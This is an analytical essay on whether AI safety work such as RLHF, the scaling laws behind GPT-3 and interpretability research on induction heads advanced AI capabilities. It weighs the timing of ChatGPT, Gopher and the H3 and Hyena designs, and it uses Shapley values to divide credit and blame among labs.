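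Habryka said he would be more persuaded by RLHF teams at organisations outside Christiano's influence. Apart from Anthropic, he knew of no laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he didn't count Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He gave the interval as a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which makes his point stronger. He did not mention Sparrow, but Irving, who worked on it, had also come from OpenAI. The three assistants therefore look more like one group's idea spreading as its members changed jobs than like three independent discoveries. Glaese and colleagues also borrowed their criteria from Anthropic, changing "honest" to "correct".

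Companies without this connection had built chatbots, some with most of the same parts. Google's LaMDA was larger than Anthropic's assistant, could look up information, and learned from people's judgements of whether its replies broke particular safety rules. Meta's BlenderBot 3 also searched the internet, and it collected ratings from its users. Neither used reinforcement learning. Their developers asked people to rate each reply separately rather than compare replies, and LaMDA learned from these ratings by supervised training.

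Schulman knew about LaMDA and its predecessor Meena, and thought they were very good at chat. But their published examples looked to him more like entertainment, with the model pretending to be a character, and he did not see a model that could help him rewrite his code. Character.AI, a startup founded by two of the engineers behind LaMDA, went further in the same direction and let the public talk to invented characters from September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT's release.

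A public chatbot was therefore coming with or without alignment researchers, and in a sense it had already arrived. Only the alignment researchers had a general assistant trained with RLHF. Google could probably have made something close to one with supervised training, if Schulman is right that several rounds of human editing would nearly have sufficed. It is harder to say whether Google would have hurried. OpenAI itself was in no great hurry and did not notice how successful its product could be. Schulman told Patel that people there forgot about the chat project for a while after seeing GPT-4, and he told Manke that the 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested the chatbot liked it, but none of them raved about it.

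### Dividing the responsibility

Suppose that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic can each set off a boom in AI on their own, and that the boom would come *D* weeks later if all three held back. If only one of them holds back, the boom still comes just as early, because the other two set it off. So each company can truthfully say that its own effect is zero, although together they brought the boom forward by *D* weeks.

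Economists have a standard way to divide a joint effect, the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine that the companies join in one at a time, and credit each with whatever it adds when it joins. Then average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(\text{those before } i \text{, and } i) - v(\text{those before } i)\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of companies and *v* is how many weeks a group brings the boom forward. Three companies can join in six orders. Whichever joins first adds *D* and the others add nothing. Each company is first in two of the six orders, so its share is 2*D*/6, or *D*/3.

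A commercial rival with no interest in alignment changes the result. Suppose *D* is 12 weeks without such a rival. Now suppose there is one, and that it would have set off the boom by itself three weeks after the others did.

| | One company holds back | All three hold back | Each company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial rival | No delay | 12 weeks' delay | 4 weeks |
| Rival three weeks behind | No delay | 3 weeks' delay | 1 week |

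This is why it matters so much whether Google was close. But the last column also depends on whom we hold responsible. The table treats the rival as part of the background. If we treat it as a fourth participant that could also have held back, its share of the original 12 weeks is 2¼ weeks and each of the others has 3¼. The shares change even though the facts don't, because they depend on whether we think the rival had a choice.

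A researcher deciding what to work on needs a forecast more than a fair division of blame, and the correct forecast is zero delay if the other companies are certain to go ahead. Ngo's point is that they were not certain to. Their researchers read the same forums, had often worked together, and said they would stop if the work did more harm than good, so an argument strong enough to stop one group might have stopped the others. If there were a 30% chance of this, and no commercial rival, successfully making the argument at one company would produce an expected delay of 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 weeks. Ngo recommends a similar general rule, that people act as if they were choosing for a significantly wider group than themselves.

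Ngo weakens this argument elsewhere. He suspects that many of these researchers were finding safety reasons for what they wanted to do anyway, and he notes that Anthropic's staff also talk about beating OpenAI and China. If he is right, they were more like ordinary commercial rivals, and a better argument about safety would not have stopped them. The claim that safety researchers could have delayed ChatGPT by agreeing to do so therefore assumes that most of them meant what they said about safety.

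Replaceability also reduces the credit for benefits as much as the blame for harm. Habryka recalled people telling him both that their work on RLHF made a real difference to safety and that others would have done it anyway. A commenter on Ngo's essay called this kind of reasoning accounting fraud. Christiano's version is more consistent. He always expected somebody to develop RLHF, but thought having it early was useful because work on the next methods could start. He also thought others would have developed it by the time it mattered commercially. On this account, the early start moved the research forward by years and the products by very little. DeepMind's history doesn't fit this well, because even in 2022 Hassabis didn't expect the method to work.

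### Holding results back

If someone else always does the work soon enough, keeping a result private should achieve nothing. Ngo mentions three cases that could test this, each in a sentence or less.

One of the three results is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Asked how many legs three dogs and two hens have, the model first writes that the dogs have 12 and the hens 4, and then adds them. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google made the technique famous in January 2022. Ngo says Janus knew about it more than a year before it became mainstream, and he understands that she did not publicise it widely because she was worried about speeding up AI. His account is second-hand, and he offers no record of what she knew or when. Google's researchers evidently did not need her help. Her silence could have delayed the technique by a year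 if a post from her would have persuaded every laboratory at once, or not at all if they would have ignored a pseudonymous stranger.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, went further in 2018 and made its research private by default. The policy is well documented, since MIRI announced it, and it had no end date. Its effect is almost impossible to judge, because outsiders can't see what they missed. MIRI reported at the end of 2020 that its main new line of research had largely failed, so there may not have been much to hide. Ngo also understands that MIRI was for a time trying to build an AGI itself, on different principles from today's systems. The policy restricted what MIRI published and did not commit it to slower work. (Ngo had contrasted MIRI and Janus with Amodei, who he said was unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper,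 but he later retracted the claim about Amodei.)

Claude is the most informative case. Anthropic has said that it had trained a first version by the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude publicly in March 2023, after ChatGPT. Bai and colleagues described a working assistant in April 2022, which confirms that Anthropic had one by that spring. The only evidence for the motive is Anthropic's own account, and a young company might have had other reasons not to launch a product.

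If Claude would have caused the same excitement as ChatGPT, Anthropic delayed the boom by six to eight months. The simple model wrongly predicts that one company's restraint has no effect, because it assumes that all three companies were ready at the same moment. When one holds back, the delay lasts until the next is ready, and OpenAI was not ready until November. But Character.AI's opening in September caused no boom, so Claude, an unfamiliar chatbot from a little-known startup, might not have either. Anthropic's restraint was also only partial. Bai and colleagues published their method in detail along with their data on helpfulness, and hoped that releasing such data would become standard practice.

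### Credit for doing nothing

Ngo praises Anthropic for not releasing Claude first, but such praise is rare. In reply, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague described the group's own experience of holding back. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed ways to get more out of language models, including giving them somewhere to write down their thoughts and building better software around them to help them act as agents. The ideas seemed likely to speed up AI, so the group didn't write them up and went on with theory. For this, the member wrote, "you get ~zero credit". The group had trouble keeping people and finding money until its funding improved in 2026. It might have become larger and more famous if it had pursued the ideas.

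The same commenter noticed that even the people the community admires for their integrity usually took the prestigious job first. Daniel Kokotajlo became well known for leaving OpenAI and warning about it. Had he been wiser and never joined, he would have had less to apologise for, but hardly anyone would have heard of him. The commenter expected most people in that position to gradually come to believe that the rewarding choice is also harmless. Someone else replied that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities but wasn't tempted, because he did not want to die.

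One proposal was to publish a cryptographic hash of each withheld idea, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but can later prove it existed. Once other people had published the idea, its original author could reveal the text and take the credit. A commenter who had considered doing this with some of their own ideas thought it wasn't worth the trouble, because proving you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps some experiments. Another guessed that having the idea is only a small part of the difficulty. Someone also suggested charging people for the harm they do instead of rewarding them for restraint, because anyone can claim not to have done something.

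Ngo accepts that most people won't make such sacrifices for long. He thinks a small community would achieve more of its goals in the long run by giving people credit for steps they didn't take and job offers they turned down, even if it stayed small because everyone who needed the status or the money left.

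## Scaling laws and the building of GPT-3

Christiano thinks critics of RLHF are attacking the wrong research, and that a stronger criticism is that people concerned about safety helped to train large language models in the first place. Amodei led that work at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues worked out the scaling laws and then built GPT-3. Several of those colleagues, including Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, later founded Anthropic with him.

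### What the formulas predict

Researchers measure a language model's error as a loss. If the model gives a 10% probability to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log 0.10, or 2.30. At 20%, the loss is 1.61. Researchers judge a model by its average loss over a large amount of text it has not seen.

For *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and eight colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in GPT-2, on text from web pages. They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the amount of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the networks' shape, but this hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers.

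Size, data and computing mattered a great deal, and the loss fell with each of them along a power law, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the computing in petaflop/s-days, assuming the developer divides it well between model size and data. Because the exponents are small, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%, doubling the data by 6% and doubling the computing by 3%. But some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off.

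Suppose a company has trained a model with 10 petaflop/s-days of computing and is deciding whether to use 3,640, the amount GPT-3 took, to train another. The third formula predicts a loss of (3.1 × 10⁷)^0.050 = 2.37 for the first model and 1.76 for the second, so the typical probability given to the right token would rise from about 9% to 17%. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, the trend continued over a further hundredfold increase in computing with only small deviations, as Brown and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

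Researchers could use the scaling-law formula to predict a model's loss, but not what the model would be able to do, such as whether GPT-3 would translate French or write working code.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a computing budget, *C*, between model size and training text. They found that larger models learn more from each token, so it was best to train a very large model on a fairly modest amount of text and stop well before it had finished improving. The best model size grew as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of text as *C*^0.27. With ten times the computing budget, a developer should therefore make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text.

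### An earlier discovery and a later correction

Joel Hestness, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, found these regularities before OpenAI did, and published them in December 2017 in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and in each case found that error fell as a power law as the amount of data grew. Better network designs reduced the error but didn't make the power law steeper. Amodei had worked at the same Baidu laboratory in 2014 and 2015, and has said that he first noticed the pattern there in speech recognition.

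Then in September 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld, at MIT, and colleagues published a formula that predicted error from model size and data together. So two groups with no particular interest in alignment had found the main result before OpenAI published its own. Kaplan and colleagues tested a much wider range of model sizes, focused on transformers, and treated computing as a budget to divide. That last step was probably the most useful commercially, because companies pay for computing.

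The advice about budgets turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as *C*^0.5. Ten times the computing should go into a model 3.2 times larger, trained on 3.2 times as much text. One of their three methods was to fit this formula:

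$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term is the loss that would remain however good the model was, because text is partly unpredictable. The second is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. DeepMind's first large model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which makes the second term 0.05 and the third 0.25, so the shortage of data added much more loss than the shortage of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its second and third terms are 0.08 and 0.16, so the total loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. These losses can't be compared with those from OpenAI's formulas, because the two teams used different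 text.

The same formula gives the least compute that could have reached each model's loss, and therefore how much compute its developer wasted. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected a flaw in the original fit, so the table shows the result with both sets of constants.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Computing used ÷ computing needed, original fit | With the 2024 constants |
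|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.2 | 1.0 |

For about two years, other companies that followed OpenAI's advice built models that were too large and trained them on too little data, and the waste got worse as budgets grew. Critics accuse the paper of speeding up AI development, but it may have unintentionally slowed some of these companies for a while.

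*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the factor of two to four that Gopher wasted equals 8 to 16 months of ordinary progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tested individual innovations from the same period. It found that most of the gain it could explain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Dividing the computing budget better therefore helped, but much less than the transformer did, so if scaling laws sped up AI a great deal, they did it mainly by persuading people to spend money.

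The correction is weak evidence about who would have found the laws without OpenAI, since Hoffmann and colleagues were checking a result they had already read. Baidu's paper is better evidence. It had publicly reported by the end of 2017 that deep learning improves predictably with scale, but no company responded by training a model a hundred times larger.

### Why safety researchers wanted larger models

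One motive was to anticipate future AI systems. In May 2018 OpenAI published an analysis by Amodei and Danny Hernandez showing that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase. They concluded that it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of the day. A formula for the loss would help with this preparation, because it could be used to estimate the loss of models that nobody had built yet.

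The other motive was to have models worth studying. Debate and amplification, the methods meant to follow RLHF, require a model that can make an argument or break a question into parts. In 2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, who later created the first GPT, tried RLHF on an LSTM language model, but the results didn't look promising enough to pursue. Models were still too weak for debate in 2019, so Irving and Amanda Askell proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people take the models' place in debates until the models were good enough.

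Amodei gave the same reason for scaling up. According to passages that Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*, Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model that was strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values and that people could then correct with feedback. Irving gives a more practical account in Mallaby's book. The team had struggled for a while to make language models follow instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

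According to Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Amodei also argued more generally that because nobody knows what AGI will look like or when it will come, OpenAI should look for systems that present some of the same opportunities and difficulties, and learn to handle those first. Hao objects that this makes sense only if AGI is coming regardless, because otherwise working on those systems helps bring it about.

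The claim that safety research needed stronger models has held up fairly well, since most of the work planned as a follow-up to RLHF seemed to start working only after GPT-3. But this shows only that somebody had to build larger models, and a safety team that waited for others to build them would have got them too. The argument could also justify building a larger model at any size, because the next one will be better at debating and more like the systems people are worried about.

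Ngo describes the logic as a chain. Amodei's work on scaling was supposed to help work like Christiano's on RLHF, which was supposed to make possible more research that directly attacks the hard parts of alignment. Every link is plausible, but a chain this long can justify nearly anything that improves a model. Ngo thinks people then began to treat Amodei as a central example of someone who cared about alignment, and that this helped him build Anthropic.

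Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. That would have been a reason to build GPT-3 whether or not it helped anyone study alignment, so the safety argument may not have been decisive.

Christiano apparently opposed the strategy. Mallaby lists him with Amodei and Irving as favouring the aggressive scaling that produced GPT-2, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported it, and Ngo understands that he argued against it inside the company. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there, only an endorsement of its safety team, which Amodei ran. Ngo thinks outsiders therefore counted Christiano's good predictions about AI in favour of OpenAI's plans. Christiano still worked with the resulting model. The RLHF team built its tools for working with large models while its colleagues were building GPT-2, and then trained GPT-2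 to write cheerful stories.

Some people also argued that language models were a safer kind of AI than the agents DeepMind was training by reinforcement learning in virtual worlds, so speeding up language models was in itself good for safety. Ngo doubts that they meant it, because alignment researchers at all three companies scaled up language models and then applied reinforcement learning to them, which seems inconsistent with fearing reinforcement learning. That doubt seems hasty, because RLHF as these teams used it only adjusted a model that already imitated human writing, with a penalty for straying far from that model. A person could consistently accept this and still worry about an agent that learns everything from reward.

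### From the curves to GPT-3

According to Anthropic's account of its own history, the scaling results helped justify training GPT-3. Amodei led the effort to spread the training across 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips.

Altman remembers the order of events a little differently. In an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?*, he said that OpenAI started with an almost religious belief that deep learning gets better with scale. Then the scaling results came in, and at some point "you have to just look at the scaling laws" and keep going. If he is right, the scaling laws confirmed an existing plan, though they could still have made it much bolder. A company can double its spending on faith, but a hundredfold increase is easier to approve when a trend has held across seven orders of magnitude.

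Other researchers had been slow to make such jumps without evidence. One commenter in a discussion of GPT-3 pointed out that the computing cost of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, had to fall to about $1,000 before anybody was fanatical enough to try it. On that view, progress was held back mainly by the difficulty of convincing people that scaling would work.

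But the published formulas alone did not convince many people. Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020 "to no fanfare and much scoffing". The consensus was that OpenAI had wasted a huge amount of compute for moderate gains on a few benchmarks. The scaling laws paper had been public for four months, and anyone who believed it should have been less surprised. People changed their minds after using GPT-3. According to another commenter, it took ChatGPT to persuade Meta's researchers that scaling could lead to superhuman AI, though Meta had already released a language model the size of GPT-3 in May 2022.

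Rivals soon had models of a similar size. Huawei announced one with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, and the Israeli company AI21 announced one with 178 billion that August. Microsoft and Nvidia followed in October with one of 530 billion.

It is less clear how long all this would have taken without OpenAI. Hao writes that the costs and the race could only have come from OpenAI, with its billionaire founders and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo disagrees, because computing kept getting cheaper and somebody else would eventually have trained a large language model. Both could be partly right, since "eventually" might mean one year or five.

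The sizes of other companies' models give a rough idea of when one of them would have matched GPT-3. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Nvidia reached 8.3 billion that August, Google 11 billion in October, and Microsoft 17 billion in February 2020. The largest model had grown elevenfold in a year, with nearly all of that growth coming before Kaplan and colleagues published. If the other companies had continued at that rate, one of them would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion by about the end of January 2021, eight months after OpenAI.

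Eight months is probably too low. The others were partly reacting to GPT-2, which had the same safety arguments behind it, and each further elevenfold rise is much harder to pay for. A comparable model from elsewhere took another 11 months, even with GPT-3 as an example to copy. But Google was already building enormous models of another kind. In June 2020, a month after GPT-3, it described a translation model with 600 billion parameters, only a small part of which was active for any one word. One of Ngo's commenters estimated that the whole safety community had sped up AI by at most two to four years. A speedup of about one or two years from GPT-2 and GPT-3 together seems reasonable, but the estimate is uncertain.

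Even the low figure is far larger than the weeks Christiano and Habryka were arguing over for ChatGPT, though it measures the delay to one kind of model and theirs measured the delay to AGI. Still, Habryka also thought GPT-3 had raised investment more than ChatGPT did, so he and Christiano roughly agree about which work deserves the most suspicion.

### Gopher

DeepMind's history shows the effect of one person carrying the idea from one company to another. Around 2018, the few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed it would need a body, even if only a simulated one. A secretive group that some colleagues called the "danger team" was building a huge virtual world named Gaia, where agents were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating each other. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. He recalls that the only people working on language did so inside similar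 game worlds.

DeepMind's leaders paid little attention to GPT-2, which looked to them more like engineering than science. In 2019, Leike gave a talk to the company's safety team arguing that AGI might be about six years away, for much the same reasons Amodei had given in an unpublished document around 2018. As far as Ngo remembers, almost nobody there agreed except Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders.

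Irving had better evidence when he arrived from OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Irving knew OpenAI had already trained models more than ten times larger than GPT-2 but could not say so openly, and that he told his new colleagues they needed to up their game. He also recreated for them a paper from his time at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough". Hassabis thought language was of limited use to a machine with no experience of the world. Irving replied that the people who wrote the text had that experience, and that their writing had captured it.

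DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, only half a year after the GPT-3 paper, but did not disclose it until it published the results in December 2021. Gopher beat the best earlier scores on about 80% of the tasks where a comparison was possible. Irving is the last author on the Gopher paper, a position that usually goes to someone who directed the work.

Safety researchers did use Gopher. Ethan Perez and colleagues had one copy of a Gopher-sized model write questions meant to draw offensive replies from another, an early case of using AI to test AI, and Irving went on to work on Sparrow. But the team that built Gopher also produced Chinchilla, which corrected OpenAI's advice on scaling and let everyone train better models with the same amount of computing. Arthur Mensch, who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, left to co-found Mistral, another company competing to build advanced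 AI.

DeepMind would surely have started working on language models eventually, since the rest of Google was already training them. Irving probably saved it months, or perhaps a year, by bringing knowledge that OpenAI hadn't published. Staff who change companies can take secrets with them even when nobody says anything they shouldn't.

### Six months of secrecy

Ngo accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back the scaling laws paper, but retracted the charge after two commenters disputed it. One said that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and told readers to search for "Foresight". The other reported hearing from a well-placed source, some years earlier, that Amodei opposed publishing it at all.

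Ngo admitted that he had no inside information. He had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's position as leader of the team and senior author of the paper. He still couldn't see how a paper would be published against the wishes of the person in charge of it, and suspected that the source was being charitable.

Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, described Foresight as a team that tested how far existing algorithms could be pushed with more data and computing power. She reported that OpenAI hid the team's results for roughly six months because it saw them as its main competitive advantage, and that it quietly posted the paper in January 2020, a few months after other researchers had published similar findings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) highlighted her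 broader finding of a gap between what OpenAI said in public and what it did in private.

There is decent evidence for the delay, but OpenAI was keeping a commercial secret, which is little evidence that Amodei was holding back for safety's sake. Only one unnamed source says he opposed publishing, and that source gave no reason for it. He might have feared a race or wanted to win one. OpenAI also went on using the results while it kept them from others. That kind of secrecy slows competitors but not the leader, and OpenAI was about to train GPT-3.

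OpenAI had tried a more public kind of restraint with GPT-2. It withheld the largest version for nine months, citing the risk of misuse, but two recent graduates of Brown University made their own copy in six months. A working model is easy to imitate once people know it is possible, but withholding a scaling law might delay competitors more. A commenter discussing GPT-4 argued that a company can't safely bet a billion dollars on a training recipe it only half understands, because a small mistake in a small model becomes a large one after scaling up 10,000-fold. Publishing exact formulas, and especially a list of what had failed, might let another competitor enter months or years earlier.

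By that reasoning, the scaling laws of 2020 were a poor guide to training models, because their advice on how to spend a computing budget was wrong. They were more useful for persuading people that larger models were worth building. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had stopped publishing how it built its models. Its report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and computing power, citing both competition and safety.

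### Forecasts and thresholds

Publishing the scaling laws may have sped up the race, but it was also meant to let people outside the companies see what was coming. The formulas are good at predicting a model's loss. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, but some other abilities remained hard to predict.

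Forecasts of dates were much worse, with errors in both directions. One forum commenter remembers people using OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time to argue that AGI was far away. They reasoned that at that rate a single training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, which nobody could afford, so progress would stall. But the rate was wrong, and researchers at Epoch AI later put the doubling time at about six months. Over seven years, that gives a 16,000-fold increase, which was affordable, instead of a 27-million-fold one.

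The people closest to the results instead overestimated how fast AI would progress. Hao found that half of OpenAI's staff expected AGI within 15 years, when much of the field doubted it was possible at all. Ngo says that Amodei and Leike were right that progress would be faster than nearly everyone thought, but that both also expected AGI to be here by now. An outsider who took the curves seriously in 2020 would have predicted progress better than most experts. But few outsiders did, which limits how much warning the curves can have given.

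Governments have used scaling laws to pick out models that need attention before anyone has tested them. If ability rises with the computing used in training, regulators can set a threshold for that computing. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 32 times as many as GPT-3's. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California's law of 2025 uses the same figure. Anthropic's first safety policy, also from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective computing had grown fourfold.

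None of these rules could have been based on a trade secret. OpenAI's leaders knew about the scaling curves by the middle of 2019 and Irving had taken the main lesson to DeepMind, so the two laboratories best placed to act on the curves did not need the paper, but legislators, academics and smaller companies did. Publishing the paper is therefore easier to defend than doing the research or spending millions of dollars acting on it.

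*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that new laws are based on the assumption that capabilities will keep growing with the amount of computing used for pre-training. If developers improve their models in other ways, such as having them reason for longer, a model could become more dangerous without crossing any regulatory threshold.

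## Interpretability: has understanding networks made them more capable?

Interpretability is a more doubtful case than RLHF or GPT-3 because people still disagree about whether it has improved any leading AI model. Many researchers took it up for safety reasons, since seeing how a model reaches its answers might let them catch it deceiving people.

The same knowledge could make AI more capable. An engineer who knows which part of a network does a job may be able to design a better part. Engineers could fix training problems sooner if they could see them. One forum commenter thought it insane that people build such complicated systems without the debugging tools that programmers have for computer graphics. Developers could find out which training data causes unwanted behaviour in a model, or change how the model behaves by altering its internal activity directly. Customers might also buy a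 system they can inspect when they wouldn't buy an opaque one. Amodei points out that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as those about mortgages.

The best-documented example of interpretability leading to better network components begins with a safety paper that Anthropic published in March 2022. That paper led to two new language model designs, H3 and Hyena.

### Induction heads

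A transformer passes information between tokens through components called attention heads, which learn different tasks. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight, then copies in information mostly from the tokens with the highest weights.

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a story mentions Zelda Quimby on its first page, and the word "Zelda" appears again later. The character wasn't in the model's training data, so the model has to get her surname from the story. This takes two heads in different layers (the example treats each word as one token). The head in the earlier layer copies into each word's position a record of the previous word, so the position of "Quimby" records that it follows "Zelda". At the second "Zelda", the head in the later layer gives most weight to any position that follows "Zelda", which makes "Quimby"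 more likely as the next word. The second head needs the first one's output, so a network with only one layer can't do this.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or a task from the text in front of it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that induction heads might account for most of this ability, if the term includes looser versions that match similar words as well as identical ones. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

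"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed early on, at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improved. When the researchers altered the networks so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The paper acknowledges that its evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

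Later work supports them, at least on artificial tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes what happened when every induction head was disabled in three models as they learned made-up sequences. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but still beat chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

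### H3 and Hyena

Attention is expensive for long texts because it compares every token with every other. If the text gets eight times longer, the number of comparisons rises 64-fold. A state space model avoids this by going through the text in order and keeping a running summary of fixed size:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

Here *u* is the input at each step, *x* is the summary and *y* is the output. The matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* usually come from training. The computation grows roughly as *N* log *N*, where *N* is the length of the text, so going from 8,192 tokens to 65,536 takes about ten times as much. But in 2022 these models were clearly worse than transformers at predicting language.

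Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two artificial tests to find out why. In the induction test, a special marker appears in a string of random letters and again at the end, and the model has to give the letter that followed the marker the first time. In the recall test, the model sees a series of letter-number pairs and then has to give the number paired with one of the letters. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", it should answer 2.

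Existing state space models did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not store whatever came after a particular token or compare tokens in different places, and designed the H3 layer to do both. In the example, one state space model stores the previous token. When the 2 arrives, a multiplication lets it through because the previous token was "a", and a second state space model stores it. When "a" comes up again, another multiplication outputs the 2. This works much like a pair of attention heads, but with parts that need less computation.

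The table shows how this worked. Its perplexities are for models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures error on ordinary text and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Layer | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | | |
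| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (ordinary transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | |

H3 nearly matched the transformer's performance, and a hybrid with two attention layers outperformed it. A larger hybrid, with 1.3 billion parameters, generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

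The last column weakens the case that interpretability helped, though. Gated State Spaces did hardly better than chance on the induction test, yet its hybrid also beat the transformer and came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid. Once a model had a little real attention, a layer designed to do the same job as attention added very little. The tests were also only a rough guide to performance on real text, since S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both but had worse perplexity.

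In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues tried to replace the remaining attention layers. They made the tests harder by using longer sequences and more symbols, and used them to choose between designs because each test took only a few minutes to run. On a recall test 131,000 tokens long, their Hyena design scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. With 355 million parameters, Hyena predicted ordinary text about as well as a GPT-style transformer of the same size (perplexity 9.2 against 9.1) and took 18% less computation to train. It ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but was slower on texts shorter than about 4,000.

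### How much the designers owed to interpretability

Poli and colleagues wrote that Hyena "would not have been possible without" several lines of earlier research, including work by Olsson and colleagues. The acknowledgement is clear, but researchers are usually generous with thanks, and in the same sentence they also credited earlier long-sequence models, including H3.

The recall test is also older than the research on induction heads. Fu and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They took the induction test from Olsson and colleagues, along with a reason to believe that such simple tasks matter for real language. Without the Olsson paper, they would still have had the recall test and known that attention did well on it. They might have trusted it less, or taken some months longer to settle on it.

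Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, came to a similar view in March 2024 after reading about Mamba, a successor to these designs. In *LawrenceC's Shortform*, he called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete capability externalities. He still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit in the Shapley sense, because studying how models do on toy tasks was not a new idea and Mamba's designers had not used the measure of induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed.

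### What became of the designs

Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the transformer. *Zoology* (2023) compared 17 language models and found that the best designs of Hyena's general type still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. An attention model with 70 million parameters beat one of these designs with 1.4 billion parameters at recalling information from real text. Earlier tests had been too easy to reveal this weakness because they required models to recall only one item at a time, whereas real text often requires them to recall many.

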